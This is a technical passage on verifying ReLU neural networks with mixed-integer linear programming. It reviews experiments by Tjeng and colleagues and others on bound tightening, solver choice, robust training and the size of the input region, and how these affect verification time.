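*Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, a follow-up paper by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, compared Sherlock with Gurobi alone on 16 trained networks. Both used the same encoding, with M chosen by interval arithmetic, so the difference in speed came from Sherlock's uphill search. On a single processor core, Gurobi alone was faster on the smaller networks, but Sherlock was faster on the six largest. On one of these, with 3,057 neurons, it cut the time from 15 hours to 67 minutes. On the largest, with 6,845 neurons, Gurobi alone timed out, while Sherlock finished in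 three and a half minutes because its uphill search found the maximum and the first LP relaxation was tight enough to prove it.

Besides changing the encoding, a user could help an unmodified solver by supplying a good early solution, which lets branch and bound discard more branches. This helps when the task is to find a maximum. It helps less with proving that the output stays below a fixed threshold, because the threshold already serves as the cut-off.

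### Progressive bound tightening

The most informative experiments are those of Tjeng and colleagues, who removed one feature of their MILP encoding at a time. Their verifier computes limits for each neuron before Gurobi starts the main search. Because linear programs take much longer than interval arithmetic, the verifier uses them only where they could improve the encoding. It goes through the network from the first layer to the last and treats each neuron as follows:

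1. It computes an upper limit on the neuron's sum by interval arithmetic. If this is 0 or less, the neuron is always inactive, and the verifier moves on.
2. It computes a lower limit in the same way. If this is 0 or more, the neuron is always active, and the verifier moves on.
3. It solves a linear program for a tighter upper limit and repeats the first test.
4. It solves a linear program for a tighter lower limit and repeats the second test.
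5. If the neuron could still be in either phase, the verifier gives it a 0/1 variable and uses the tightest limits in its constraints.

For the neuron with z = r + s − 1.2, interval arithmetic gives limits of −1.2 and 0.8, which leave the phase undecided. The linear program in the third step lowers the upper limit to −0.2, so the neuron is inactive and the verifier saves time by skipping the fourth step. The verifier never needs linear programs for neurons in the first layer, because the inputs in these queries can vary independently and interval arithmetic already gives exact limits.

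Stopping early doesn't weaken the encoding, because tighter limits on a stable neuron's sum wouldn't improve it. For a neuron that stays unstable, the verifier solves both linear programs, and the neuron's limits are as tight as if the verifier had used linear programs for the whole network.

The verifier treats the network's outputs in a similar way. An image is safe if no wrong digit can score higher than the right one, and checking this involves finding the maximum of several scores. If the highest possible score for a 7 is below the lowest possible score for a 3, then 7 can't be the maximum, so the verifier drops it. On the network in the next test, this removed an average of 6.6 digits per image.

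### What each part of the encoding contributed

Tjeng and colleagues ran their test on a convolutional network for digit recognition, in which each neuron in the early layers takes input from only a small patch of the image. The network had 4,804 ReLUs, and its training had made it robust to small changes. For each image, the solver had to determine whether changing every pixel by up to a tenth of its range could change the network's answer. The main search had a limit of 1,200 seconds. The times in the table are averages per image.

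| Version | Time to compute limits | Time for main search | Branch-and-bound nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete encoding | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| Limits that hold for every possible image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric limits −M and M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

Progressive tightening roughly halved the time needed to compute bounds. It had almost no effect on the main search, and the number of nodes stayed the same, which confirms that stopping the tightening early loses nothing.

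In the third version, the verifier computed limits on the hidden neurons once for all possible images, and only afterwards restricted the input to one image's neighbourhood. Computing the limits took an hour, which the table leaves out, but this adds only about 0.4 seconds per image over the 10,000 images of the standard test set. The main search, however, took about 700 times longer. The MILP still contained all the information about the small input region, but that information no longer affected the limits.

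Symmetric limits, which several earlier MILP verifiers used, had the largest effect. They keep the encoding exact and don't change the number of constraints per unstable neuron, but the main search took more than 1,500 times longer with them. The true factor is larger because 3% of the searches stopped at the time limit.

The time to compute the limits also rose more than a thousandfold and accounts for nearly all of the total of 4,598 seconds. Looser triangles leave more neurons undecided, so the verifier has to solve more linear programs, but this explains only a small part of the increase. The second version solved at least one linear program for every neuron after the first layer and needed only 7.66 seconds, and no version needs more than two per neuron. Each linear program must therefore have become hundreds of times slower, for reasons that are unclear.

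These tests separate the effect of the limits' quality from that of the encoding's size, because Gurobi received an exact one-variable encoding each time. With poor limits, it was hundreds or thousands of times slower. Tjeng and colleagues infer that their verifier would be several orders of magnitude faster than three of the earlier verifiers, including that of Cheng and colleagues, but they couldn't test this directly because none of the three had public code.

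They also kept the encoding and changed the solver. Gurobi took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds. The choice of solver changed the average time about tenfold, far less than the choice of limits did, so GLPK with good limits was much faster than Gurobi with symmetric ones.

The solver still mattered for the hardest images, since GLPK left 3.8% of all images undecided and Gurobi left none. GLPK's reported average time also seems too low, because the undecided runs alone, at the full 1,200 seconds each, would bring it to 46 seconds. If the average excluded those runs, including them would still raise it only to about 80 seconds.

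Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. This comparison is less reliable than the tests above because they took Reluplex's times from another paper, possibly measured on different computers. The digit networks were also small, with two or three layers of 20 neurons. Still, the comparison reverses the 2017 result, in which Gurobi used a much weaker encoding.

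### How much depended on training and small input regions

The verifier's most striking result was on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, more than 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The network classified small colour photographs, and Gurobi reached the time limit on only 0.31% of them. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered photographs, and the verifier proved it robust on only 22%.

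Most of the networks in these tests had also been trained to resist small changes, which made many of their neurons stable. The table compares five digit-recognition networks for the same size of change. "Undecided" is the share of images for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a violation.

| Hidden layers | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
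| 1 of 500 | to suit a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |
| 2 of 200 | on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 0 |
| small convolutional | on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| small convolutional | to suit a linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0 |
| large convolutional | to suit a linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |

A semidefinite relaxation is another convex approximation, which uses products of variables as well as the variables themselves. The network trained for this relaxation was the hardest of the five, although it was one of the smallest. The two small convolutional networks had identical layers, but one took almost 40 times longer than the other because of its weights.

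Tjeng and colleagues found that running time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. But the number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the results either. The first and last networks in the table each had about 300 unstable neurons, but their rates of undecided images were very different. One reason may be that the verifier could rule out an average of 6.9 digits on the large convolutional network but none on the single-layer network. The photograph network had about 1,900 unstable neurons, yet took only 15 seconds per image.

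Gurobi did very little searching on the easiest networks. On the small network trained to suit a linear relaxation, it explored no branch-and-bound nodes for more than 95% of the images, because the limits and the first relaxation had already settled the query. These results show how much good limits can help, but they provide little evidence of how well a MILP solver searches when the limits leave many phases open.

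The input region mattered as much as the training. That network had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once Tjeng and colleagues allowed changes just beyond that limit, from about 0.102. A network with the same layers, trained to resist changes of up to 0.4, took only 5 seconds per image to verify, but it was less accurate and misclassified 26% of unchanged images.

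Sparser weights also helped. In the single-layer network of 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, then scaled up the rest. The average solve time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. The network's error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Zero weights reduce the size of the MILP and narrow the range of its coefficients, which makes rounding errors less of a problem.

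Queries on ACAS Xu have neither of these advantages. The networks were not trained for robustness, and many of the properties cover wide ranges of every input. This may be why Gurobi, even with limits from Planet's relaxation, solved fewer of Bunel and colleagues' 188 properties than Reluplex did. Limits computed once, before the search, are less useful when the input range is wide.

### MILP solvers since 2019

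With good bounds, general MILP solvers were among the strongest verifiers for a while. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that Gurobi with Planet's bounds, called MIPplanet, was one of the two best methods in an earlier comparison on a small convolutional digit network, where it did significantly better than Planet and Reluplex. The paper also compares MIPplanet with a newer MILP method on 100 queries about a network for colour photographs, with a time limit of one hour. MIPplanet was faster on 78 of them and took an average of 1,732 seconds, compared with 2,737 for the newer method. Both averages are a large part of the hour, so these queries were already near the limit of what either method could do.

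The leading verifiers have since turned to fast bound propagation, often on graphics processors, and now use a MILP solver mainly as one component. Where α,β-CROWN still uses one, a specialised program computes the bounds and the general solver does the search, as in Ehlers's experiment.

The number of neurons a MILP solver can handle depends on how the network was trained and how large the input region is. Gurobi could handle tens of thousands of ReLUs when networks were robustly trained and input regions were small, but in tests by Salman and colleagues on ordinarily trained networks, 200 hidden neurons were too many for some queries.
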